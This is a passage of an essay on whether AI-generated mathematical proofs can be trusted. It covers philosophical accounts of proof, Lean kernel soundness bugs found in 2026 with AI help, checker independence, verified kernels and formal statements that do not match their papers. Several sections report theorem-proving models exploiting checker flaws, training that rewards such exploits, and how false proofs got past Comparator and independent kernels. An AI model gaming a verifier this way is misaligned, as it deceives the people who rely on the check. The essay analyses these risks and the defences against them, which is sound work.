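- People with the right training could grasp its content, and why it is supposed to be correct, from a presentation of it. De Toffoli calls such an argument shareable.
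- Someone has checked all its parts, judged them correct and accepted it as a proof.
- It broadly meets the standards of the mathematical community it addresses.

On her account, people are mathematically justified in believing a theorem if and only if they have a simil-proof of it, which involves being able to explain and defend the argument. Someone who relies on an expert's word may still be justified, and may even know that the theorem is true, but that justification is not mathematical.

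None of these conditions concerns where the argument came from. When the expert accepts the page-long proof, it becomes a simil-proof, and she has the same kind of justification as she would if a colleague had written it. This account fits the case better than the claim that a language model's proof can never justify a theorem mathematically. It also explains what is wrong with submitting a model's proof that one cannot defend. The person who submits it lacks mathematical justification even if the proof is correct, as does a human coauthor who has not understood the paper.

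The source of an argument can still affect how confident its readers should be. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022), which De Toffoli co-wrote, points out that it makes no sense to compare the reliability of genuine proofs, since all are correct. But some simil-proofs are more likely than others to be genuine. In De Toffoli's view, confidence should depend on how many people have checked an argument for themselves and how long it has been accepted. She warns that checks may not be independent, so counting them is not enough. For the same reason, three runs of the model that wrote a proof should count for less than three experts checking it separately.

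De Toffoli disagrees with Duede and Davey about formal proofs too long for any group of people to grasp. Such a proof is not shareable, so on De Toffoli's definition it isn't a proof. Duede and Davey think it can still give a priori knowledge. The disagreement is partly about the word "proof", since De Toffoli allows that people can have good grounds for believing a theorem without one. But she also holds that the main function of mathematical justification is to ensure that the community can correct its errors. People can do some of this for a long formal proof by running it through independent checkers, but they cannot follow the argument and see for themselves where it goes wrong.

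### What a correct proof contributes

People who agree that a theorem is true may still disagree about the value of its proof. Weatherall and Wolfson define a proof's epistemic value as how well it serves the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

They argue that formal correctness is not sufficient because mathematicians want to understand mathematical structures. A formally correct proof may establish something trivial or something that has no bearing on the rest of mathematics, or it may establish an interesting theorem in a way that nobody can follow. None of these proofs helps mathematicians understand what they are studying.

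They give three reasons for thinking it is not necessary. First, there is no single formal system that every valuable proof must fit. For example, Gerhard Gentzen had to use a principle beyond the usual axioms of arithmetic to prove that those axioms do not lead to a contradiction. Second, mathematicians routinely accept new results without formalizing them. Third, mistaken arguments can be very fruitful. In 1900 Henri Poincaré claimed that a certain test was enough to identify the three-dimensional sphere. This was false, but the error led him to a counterexample and then to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for most of the next century.

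Weatherall and Wolfson do accept that a mistaken proof justifies nothing by itself, and that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments. They could therefore agree with Duede and Davey that a formal check shows a theorem to be true, yet still think the proof was worth very little.

They apply this to AI, calling its mathematical text "essentially sterile" even if nobody could tell it from a mathematician's. In their view, the contribution is what a mathematician thinks of while engaging with the text. A reviewer objected that a well-written AI proof of a difficult conjecture would surely be worth more than the work of a lone genius who solved the same problem and told nobody. They agreed that mathematics is a group activity, but answered that the AI proof would have value only if it led mathematicians to engage with it as they do with one another's work.

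The page-long proof can meet that requirement. If the expert understands why the theorem is true after reading it, the proof has helped her as much as a colleague's would. An unread paper by a human author contributes no more to other mathematicians than an unread page from a model. One difference is that the human author probably learned something while writing the paper, though this varies. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* observes that a person can produce a paper by mechanical manipulation, with little thought about what it means, while someone else may study an AI-generated result deeply and explain it well.

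One of that paper's two authors reports that in September 2026 a journal asked him for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician, and that he began to suspect AI had written all of it. He felt that it should meet different standards from a paper written without AI a year earlier, but he found it hard to say why. Doubts about whether it was correct did not explain his unease.

Klowden and Tao are more concerned about the effects of having very many such proofs. They say that experienced mathematicians get an impression of an argument, or its "smell", before checking the individual steps. One good sign is that the argument makes clear which parts contain the key ideas and which are routine. This clarity also makes a proof more robust, because a reader who understands the strategy can often repair a local mistake such as a wrong sign.

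Klowden and Tao expect that a model trained only to produce formally correct proofs could produce "odorless" ones, which pass every formal test but give little insight. They mention Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were formally correct but full of redundant or inexplicable steps. They fear a flood of papers with correct, new results from which neither authors nor readers learn much. They add that such papers could leave a bad impression and deter people who would use AI carefully.

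This objection does not apply to a single readable proof, and people also publish correct papers that teach little. But Klowden and Tao give a reason to expect AI to make the problem worse. When every proof took painstaking work, mathematicians mostly worked on questions they found interesting. If proofs come to take little work, mathematicians lose this reason to be selective. Better proof checkers would not help, because the problem is which theorems people choose to prove and publish.

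### Claims about reliability that events have overtaken

Several of these works describe models that were much weaker than those of late 2026. In a paper that appeared online on 31 December 2025, Tanswell and Berg acknowledge recent progress but still call the models' mathematical performance inconsistent, and much of the evidence they cite comes from tests of GPT-4. They also describe reliable autoformalization as a distant prospect, but less than nine months later Anthropic announced its AI-generated formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Riehl's remark that language models tend to get even the simplest numerical calculations badly wrong is also out of date.

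Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026 that fully autonomous AI could not yet resolve deep conjectures, but warned that new advances might overtake their assessment. They also estimated that formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in some seventeen million lines of Lean code. Weatherall and Wolfson's description of AI proving theorems beyond the reach of human mathematicians as a "speculative possibility" is now also out of date.

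These changes do not affect Duede and Davey's argument, which does not depend on how often models are right. But they make the worries about understanding more pressing, because there are now far more correct proofs that nobody has had time to understand. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts.

Tanswell and Berg's argument is harder to defend. It is meant to hold however reliable models become, and they are right that any finite record fits many rules. But human mathematicians have finite records too, so the argument singles out models only if there is good reason to expect models in particular to diverge from us. Part of their reason was that models were already behaving strangely, but the evidence came largely from older systems. If newer models keep agreeing with mathematicians on unfamiliar problems, people will gradually gain the kind of experience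 with models that they already have with one another. Tanswell and Berg could still point to differences in biology and upbringing, but these matter less if they no longer lead to different mathematics.

A list of famous successes is not enough to show such agreement, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Researchers would get better evidence by choosing a set of problems in advance, having experts check every proof that a model offered, and recording how many proofs were wrong and whether the mistakes were of a kind that people make.

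## False proofs accepted by the checking software, July to October 2026

A proof assistant is meant to make a language model's track record irrelevant, but this works only if the proof assistant's kernel has no faults. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture, and over the next two months people working with AI found more ways to make it accept false theorems.

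### The Collatz case

The Collatz conjecture is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof did not use the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean's command for listing axioms listed none. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, a Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

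Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove anything. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by n shows that every number n equals 0. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

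Two unrelated faults had let the proof through. When a user defines a new kind of mathematical object, the kernel has to check every part of the definition. But when it converted certain complicated definitions into a simpler form, it dropped some parts without checking them. Kumar's proof had a meaningless expression in one of those parts. Nanoda did check that part, but the week-old version that accepted the proof had a different fault that made it miss the expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported that fault, and the current version no longer had it.

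A user was very unlikely to hit the kernel fault by accident. The part of Lean that translates what people type would have rejected the expression, so the proof had to include a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. The fault therefore gives little reason to doubt older proofs written in good faith. Some users suggested restricting such programs. De Moura replied that a cheat could also write Lean's stored files directly, so the kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself.

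More worryingly, Lean's release notes (2026) warn that the fault worked even against Comparator, the separate tool that Lean's manual recommends for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

### What the AI had been asked to do

The available accounts suggest that Kumar was deliberately demonstrating a fault in the checker. The case would be evidence that AI systems cheat at mathematics if he had asked an AI to settle the conjecture and it had secretly attacked the checker instead. The release notes credit Kumar with discovering the fault and showing that a proof could exploit it together with the one in nanoda. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two specialists in formal verification, Max and Thomas, bet on whether worse cases will follow. Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching his company. The company uses Candle, a rival proof checker that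 Kumar helped to write.

It is less clear how much of the search the AI did on its own. The proof exploited a fault in nanoda that someone had just reported. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, suggested that several people found such faults at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

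In December, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which a person made an agent look sneaky. Breitner is well placed to hear of such attempts, though he is least likely to hear of those that succeed. Max points out that OpenAI reported several kernel faults to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models were looking for faults or came across them while trying to score well in training.

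An AI system can exploit a flaw in a proof checker without intending to cheat. In May 2025 members of Lean's online forum were already discussing an exploit that DeepSeek Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, had found. Developers train such models by trial and error, rewarding proofs that the checker accepts. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, drew the general lesson that if the checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will find it, and training will then reward exploiting it as if it were good mathematics. Rute (2025) warned in December that AI might come to exploit a genuine fault in Lean's kernel, though he said that deceptive proofs of any kind had been rare so far.

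### How a long search weakens a passed check

How many attempts failed before one passed can matter a great deal, but only if the checker is imperfect. The figures in the following example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an AI system searches for a proof of a conjecture and has a 10% chance of finding a valid one. If it doesn't, the checker has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each false attempt. We then learn that the checker has accepted a proof.

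If the system made a single attempt, the probability of a valid, accepted proof was 0.1, and the probability of a false, accepted one was 0.9 × 0.000001. The probability that the accepted proof is valid is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0000009) ≈ 0.99999

Now suppose that the system keeps going, and that a failed search consists of 100,000 false attempts. The probability that at least one of them fools the checker is

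1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The probability that the accepted proof is valid falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.095) ≈ 0.54

The checker is the same in both cases, and the file a reader receives may be too, but the number of chances for the checker to accept a false proof has changed.

Next, add a second checker that catches all but one in a thousand of the false attempts that fool the first. Each attempt now has a one-in-a-billion chance of fooling both, so a failed search of 100,000 attempts does so with probability of about 0.0001. The probability that the accepted proof is valid rises to

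0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

This depends on how often the second checker catches the false proofs that the first one misses. Suppose its developers know only that it misses one false proof in a thousand overall. They can use that figure here only if the two checkers' failures are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a false proof that the first missed than to miss any other false proof. If the second checker misses half of the false proofs that the first misses, the answer is only about 0.69. If it misses all of them, the answer is still 0.54.

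Checkers can fail to be independent in several ways. One checker may copy part of another. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had copied that part of the design. Programmers working separately may also make similar mistakes in the same difficult place. According to Lean's release notes, a later fault let a bogus proof past both the official kernel and nanoda, although the developers believed that lean4lean did not have it.

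The Collatz proof exploited two unrelated programming faults. Someone who can test attempts against both checkers can search for a proof that fools both, so writing the checkers separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. De Moura was more hopeful, concluding that independent checking still works because the proof needed two distinct faults, one of which was already out of date. He is right that the second checker made cheating harder, but the author had access to both programs, so multiplying their failure rates is not a justified way to estimate the chance that both fail.

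The example also assumes, for simplicity, that every attempt has the same small chance. A system that repeats one mistake gains nothing from a longer search, while one that reads the kernel's code may improve its chances with each attempt. If the kernel has no fault that a proof can exploit, the number of attempts makes no difference.

### More faults found with AI

On 22 July, before the Collatz case, Lean's developers released a fix for another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A cheat could exploit this fault only by running a program inside the same process as the kernel, so the exploit did not work against Comparator.

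After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in the kernel. It found several, and the developers fixed them all. The September release of Lean fixed three more faults that could let false theorems through, and the developers attribute their discovery to adversarial testing with AI. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura's comment that "this is going to keep happening", because AI systems are so good at exploiting these faults.

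Faults outside the kernel can also lead Lean to accept false proofs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one that the security company Trail of Bits came across while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in Lean's operation for extracting part of a text. When the operation was used to extract one character at an extremely distant position, Lean's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave the whole text. A short file could use both versions to prove that an empty text was not empty, and then derive Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction.

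Ordinary precautions worked in this case. The proof used an option that lets Lean rely on compiled code, which appeared as an extra entry in the list of axioms the theorem depended on. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and dealt with the rest within five days.

It is hard to say whether so many discoveries should make people trust Lean more or less. They show that the kernel had more faults than its users thought, but most of these faults existed before anyone used AI to look for them, and each repair leaves fewer to find. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) describes two opposite reactions. One is that a Lean proof is certainly correct because of how Lean works, and the other is that checking in Lean now tells us very little. The summer's record supports neither, because the known exploits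 were real but needed unusual code, and a larger search has more chances to find another exploit.

### Whether experts would notice

People may catch flawed proofs that the checking software accepts. Max bet Thomas $256 that, within a year, someone would publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be an exploit or a subtle mistake in the formal statement. Max expects companies to train models heavily on theorem proving, because the checker can score the results automatically, and he thinks such training consistently produces models that cheat.

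Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, also expects more faults and cheating, but bet that experts would spot the cheating in time. He argues that an exploit is hard to hide because it has to look normal in every way an investigator might examine it. For example, if someone writes out the strange definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code and feeds it back in, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. An investigator can test every definition in a file this way automatically.

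The false Collatz proof was fairly easy to catch. The claim was sensational, so people looked closely, and Max says that anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheating, as could Claude. Thomas concedes that a small exploit would be much harder to find in a very large proof, and AI systems can now easily write 100 million lines. Experts might also never look at a false proof of an obscure lemma. Thomas's tests would help in both cases, but only if someone thought to run them.

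### Paulson's criticism of Lean's design

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, traces the problem to how much Lean puts in its kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published two days after Gopinathan's report, compares Lean with systems that build complicated definitions from a few basic principles.

The July fault was in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which are collections defined by the ways of building their members. For example, the whole numbers can be built by starting with 0 and giving every number a successor. Lean's kernel has rules for inductive types built in. In Isabelle and HOL Light, programs outside the kernel instead construct these types from more basic notions and prove that they behave as they should. Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil".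 The construction is tedious, but if a programmer makes a mistake in it, the proof fails instead of introducing a contradiction.

Paulson also criticizes proof objects, the complete records that Lean keeps so that other programs can recheck a proof. HOL Light and its relatives do not need them, because their programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem. He compares storing these records to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare does not work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed.

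De Moura's report, which appeared two days later, weakens that part of the criticism. Nanoda caught all the further faults that Selsam's AI had found, so a second checker does sometimes help. Proof objects also help protect against a dishonest author. Lean can export them to a file that contains no executable code, and a reader can check that file without running anything the author wrote.

Paulson's point about the size of the kernel is stronger. Breitner thinks the theory behind these definitions was always plausible, but agrees that the bookkeeping made programming mistakes more likely. In August he released a tool that rebuilds Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the copies follow the same rules, which is close to the laborious work Paulson recommends. Paulson advises anyone mainly concerned with soundness to use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, though he acknowledges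 that Isabelle has had faults too. For most mathematicians who use Lean, switching would mean giving up Mathlib.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Testing can find faults in a kernel but cannot show that none remain. Carneiro had been working for years on a proof that lean4lean never accepts a false theorem. Breitner did not want to wait for it, so on 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. That checker was too slow, and he abandoned it. His later checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it could accept.

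On 15 October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche was the first kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" here means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a way to interpret the definitions as sets so that the theorems are true. No model makes 0 = 1 true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it, however many attempts a search makes. The consistency proof rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz case, but only under certain assumptions.

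One assumption is that the set theory is consistent. Hales explains that mathematicians can translate a type theory like Lean's into ordinary set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Few of them worry about these axioms, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove them consistent without assuming something at least as strong.

Another is that the official kernel was right to accept the consistency proof. This looks circular, since the kernel's faults prompted the work, but a fault would now matter only if it affected this one proof, rather than any of the thousands that strangers submit. The proof is public, and specialists can study it and check it with other software for as long as they like.

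A proof about con-leche's code also assumes that the compiler and the other software needed to run the code work correctly. This matters because, in the fault that Ilunga described, the compiled program gave a different answer from Lean's own definition. To reduce the risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to be in Rust's compiler too, so running both kernels protects against most such faults.

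Lean now comes with the external kernels con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs them all. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The larger difficulty is the size of AI-generated proofs. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current way of running external kernels will not work for projects that large.

Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science and civilisation. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese press account of his post, reports that he also raised a question about the repairs, which was how anyone can show that AI systems that helped search the kernel for faults did not leave hidden ones behind. The same question applies to con-leche, which Claude wrote. A consistency proof is a better answer than a promise that the AI behaved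 well, because if the proof is valid, con-leche has no hidden fault of the kind it excludes, whatever Claude's motives. People still need to read the statement of the consistency theorem and check that it describes the program they are running.

In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote a 1979 critique of program verification, treat the question of who checks the checker as one of three fatal objections to automated proof. They open with a passage from Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* in which one character asks how we know that proof checking is always accurate, and another replies that we know nothing for certain. Each new check does rest on something else, but so does trust in referees, who may be wrong and whose judgement nobody has proved reliable. A chain of checks can still be worth having even if it has no certain end. After October, a false theorem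 had to get past more programs, written in different languages and in some cases supported by proofs.

### What a proof's history adds to a passed check

How a proof was found does not change whether it is valid, but it matters to a reader who knows only that the checker accepted it. In the worked example, the most useful fact about the proof's history was the number of attempts. The prover's track record also matters, because it affects the starting probability of 0.1. If the system had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a valid proof, as might be reasonable for a famous open problem, a proof accepted after a search of 100,000 attempts would have only about a 0.01 probability of being valid. A reader would also want to know whether the system was rewarded for passing the check, and which checkers it could test its attempts against.

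She can partly make up for what she doesn't know by using a checker that the system could not have tested its proofs against, much as a referee can rerun the Miller–Rabin test with fresh random bases. A kernel written or repaired after the search ended gives better evidence than one the system could probe during it. The Collatz proof passed an old version of nanoda but not the current one. A new kernel with the same mistakes as its predecessor would be much less useful.

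How a proof was found also matters less as checkers improve. If each false attempt had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being accepted, an accepted proof in the example would have a probability above 0.999999 of being valid, even after 100,000 false attempts. A reader with checkers that good would have little reason to ask how many attempts the system had made.

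## What a formal check does not cover, September to November 2026

Better kernels make it safer to believe that a formal statement has a proof. They do not help with the step from that statement to the theorem people care about. On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, writing on his blog Xena, set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code before believing that it shows a theorem to be correct:

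1. Does the formal statement say what the informal one says?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a fault in the kernel?

### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard gives a two-line formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, whereas Fermat's claim was only about positive integers. The formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

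People would soon notice this mistake, because a sound kernel would reject every attempt to prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone added the condition that n is a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a short proof based on one of Fermat's own arguments, and a careless reader might think Lean had checked Wiles's theorem.

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a statistics project. The theorem is about a sequence of random results, such as a gambler's gains and losses in a fair game. Each result is unknown before its round, and its average, given everything known so far, is zero. The formal version mistakenly required each result to be known before its round. The average of a result you already know is the result itself, so every result had to be zero. Lean correctly checked the proof, but the theorem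 covered only games in which nobody wins or loses anything. The project later fixed the definition.

It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. *Paper2Lean* (2026) reports on an AI system that formalized 20 research papers. Experts compared 494 formal items with the papers and judged 473 faithful. Lean had accepted the other 21, about 4%, even though they did not match the papers. Qiu and colleagues classify 110 of their 197 examples as mismatches, but this is not an error rate, because they found the examples by searching projects' histories for discrepancies.

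They also tested whether language models could make the comparison. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with the reference answers 83% of the time, while calling everything a mismatch would have scored 56%. The 83% is hard to interpret because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, drafted the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases where that model was uncertain.

AI reviewers seem to be able to miss many serious errors. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who then looked at the results. One of them examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

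### Statements that take thousands of lines to define

A person who knows the subject can often do this check quickly. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to confirm later that AI had formalized his own papers correctly. But he already knew what his theorems were supposed to mean.

A formal statement a few lines long may depend on definitions elsewhere. If those are in Mathlib, experts have reviewed them. But Mathlib does not yet have the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a problem about spaces defined by polynomial equations. When Buzzard wrote, a formal statement of the conjecture submitted to Google DeepMind's collection needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

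Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The theorem states that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The file with Axiom's formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

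A proof can rule out some errors in the definitions it uses. Suppose the library defines one of the sporadic groups wrongly. The real group is then missing from the list of finite simple groups, so the claim that the list is complete is false and has no valid proof. But a proof does not rule out definitions that are too broad. If a mistake lets one entry cover groups that it shouldn't, the list is still complete, and the theorem may be easier to prove. The formal Hodge conjecture lacks even this partial check because it has no proof.

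Software can reduce how much a person has to read. Qiu and colleagues mention a project on Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, whose main theorem depends on a network of 227 items. A program picked out 14 that a person needs to read to understand what the theorem says.

### Compiling 13 million lines

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was harder to compile than most projects, which take a single command. Buzzard first tried on his own machine, isolating the AI-generated code from his files in case it deleted them, but the machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

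Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code has over 13.4 million lines and took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The code also passed the checking tool Comparator. The proof follows a 1995 account of Wiles and Taylor's argument and covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. This is enough because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and people had already formalized the smaller cases.

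Few readers have a machine like that, so most have to take Buzzard's word that the code compiles. Anthropic lent him the machine, but it also published the code, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test on another machine.

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and he says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about it from the formal version. He thinks it matters because it shows that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in days. He expects this to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly proved. He is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof because he wants to add reusable definitions to Mathlib and create a document that helps people explore the argument.

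Lean changes, so code that compiles today may not compile next year. The owner of a small website checked its 26 Lean files using versions of Buzzard's questions and published the results as Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The larger problem was that thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files proved.

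### Whether the code proves the statement

Code can contain the right statement and compile without proving it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a central theorem may depend, through a chain of other results, on a `sorry` elsewhere in the project. An author may also have added an axiom that assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

Comparator guards against both by comparing the AI's proof with a separate file that contains the intended statement, and by allowing only the axioms the user lists. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, list the three standard axioms. However, a pass is only as informative as the statement file. If an AI system wrote that file too, someone still has to check whether it states the right theorem.

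For the remaining question, about kernel faults, Breitner recommends running several independent checkers.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of results from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes 372 groups of results and adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The two descriptions are compatible because OpenAI grouped related papers. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 groups for theoretical computer science.

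Buzzard reports that around 45% of the papers (about 325) and 290 theorems came with Lean code. The theorem count is probably lower because several papers can deal with the same theorem. Both counts also depend on the date, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formal proofs as it obtained them.

For around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but not the headline result. OpenAI supplied that statement in a file meant for Comparator, so a pass would confirm the corollary but not the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which links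 topology and category theory, has the same problem.

Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed that the code always proved the main theorem. OpenAI also disclosed some smaller discrepancies. Qiu and colleagues mention a paper whose theorem concerns a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from triangles. OpenAI acknowledges in its notes that the formal version leaves out "two-dimensional". Leaving out a condition makes a theorem stronger if the condition is an assumption, but weaker if it describes an object that the theorem says exists.

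The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three came with Lean code, and OpenAI had warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues". The withdrawals are only weak evidence that formalization catches such errors, because the three papers shared a single mistake and more than half of all the papers in the release had no Lean code.

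Buzzard had no reason to think that the papers with Lean code would fail his tests, but by mid-November nobody had applied them systematically. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of the collection as a whole, saying that many of the written versions differ from the formal ones "in subtle or significant ways" and that most of the written versions are impenetrable.

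### The Navier–Stokes theorem

Buzzard's questions concern whether a theorem is correct, so none of them asks whether the formal proof follows the written one. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a case where the two differ. The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. Proving any one of four statements would settle the official prize problem. In statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats. In statements C and D, for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution continues forever.

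OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. Anyone can pick a flow whose speed becomes infinite and define f as the force the equation then requires, but keeping f smooth is difficult. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, though its energy stays finite. The terms for acceleration, momentum transfer, pressure and viscosity become very large, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

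OpenAI's agents had a written proof about 88 hours after the first of them were launched, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of the Lean code, lists formal versions of statements C and D for every positive viscosity. These statements use standard notions such as derivatives and integrals, so they should be much easier to check than the definitions of the sporadic groups. Avigad and colleagues write that there seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. Mathematicians also dispute who deserves credit for the ideas.

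### Two proofs that do not match

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the formal proof is not a translation of the written one. They work through two examples.

One step in the paper recovers a function from its rate of change, F, in a fixed direction. To bound the first m derivatives of the recovered function, the paper uses bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs bounds on m + 5.

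The functions here repeat in two directions, so they can be split into waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. The paper's argument then runs:

1. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the size of its wave with frequency k is at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Recovering the original function can multiply this by up to a constant times 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives can multiply it by up to a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³.
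4. The terms for all the waves must have a finite sum. In two dimensions they do if the power is greater than 2, so 3 is enough.

The Lean proof ends with a power of 4, so it needs an extra derivative. Its result is weaker than the paper's, but the comparison gives no reason to think the paper's result is wrong.

The other example comes from an argument that two solutions to the same problem must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean version also uses how sharply that difference varies from place to place, which makes the bounds hard to compare. The paper cites earlier work for a fact about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about it and an additional inequality. The AI may have taken a different route because a formal proof can't simply cite a book.

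Such mismatches are a natural result of how AI systems formalize proofs. The system writes a formal proof using the written one as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it, whether or not the formal proof still follows the original argument.

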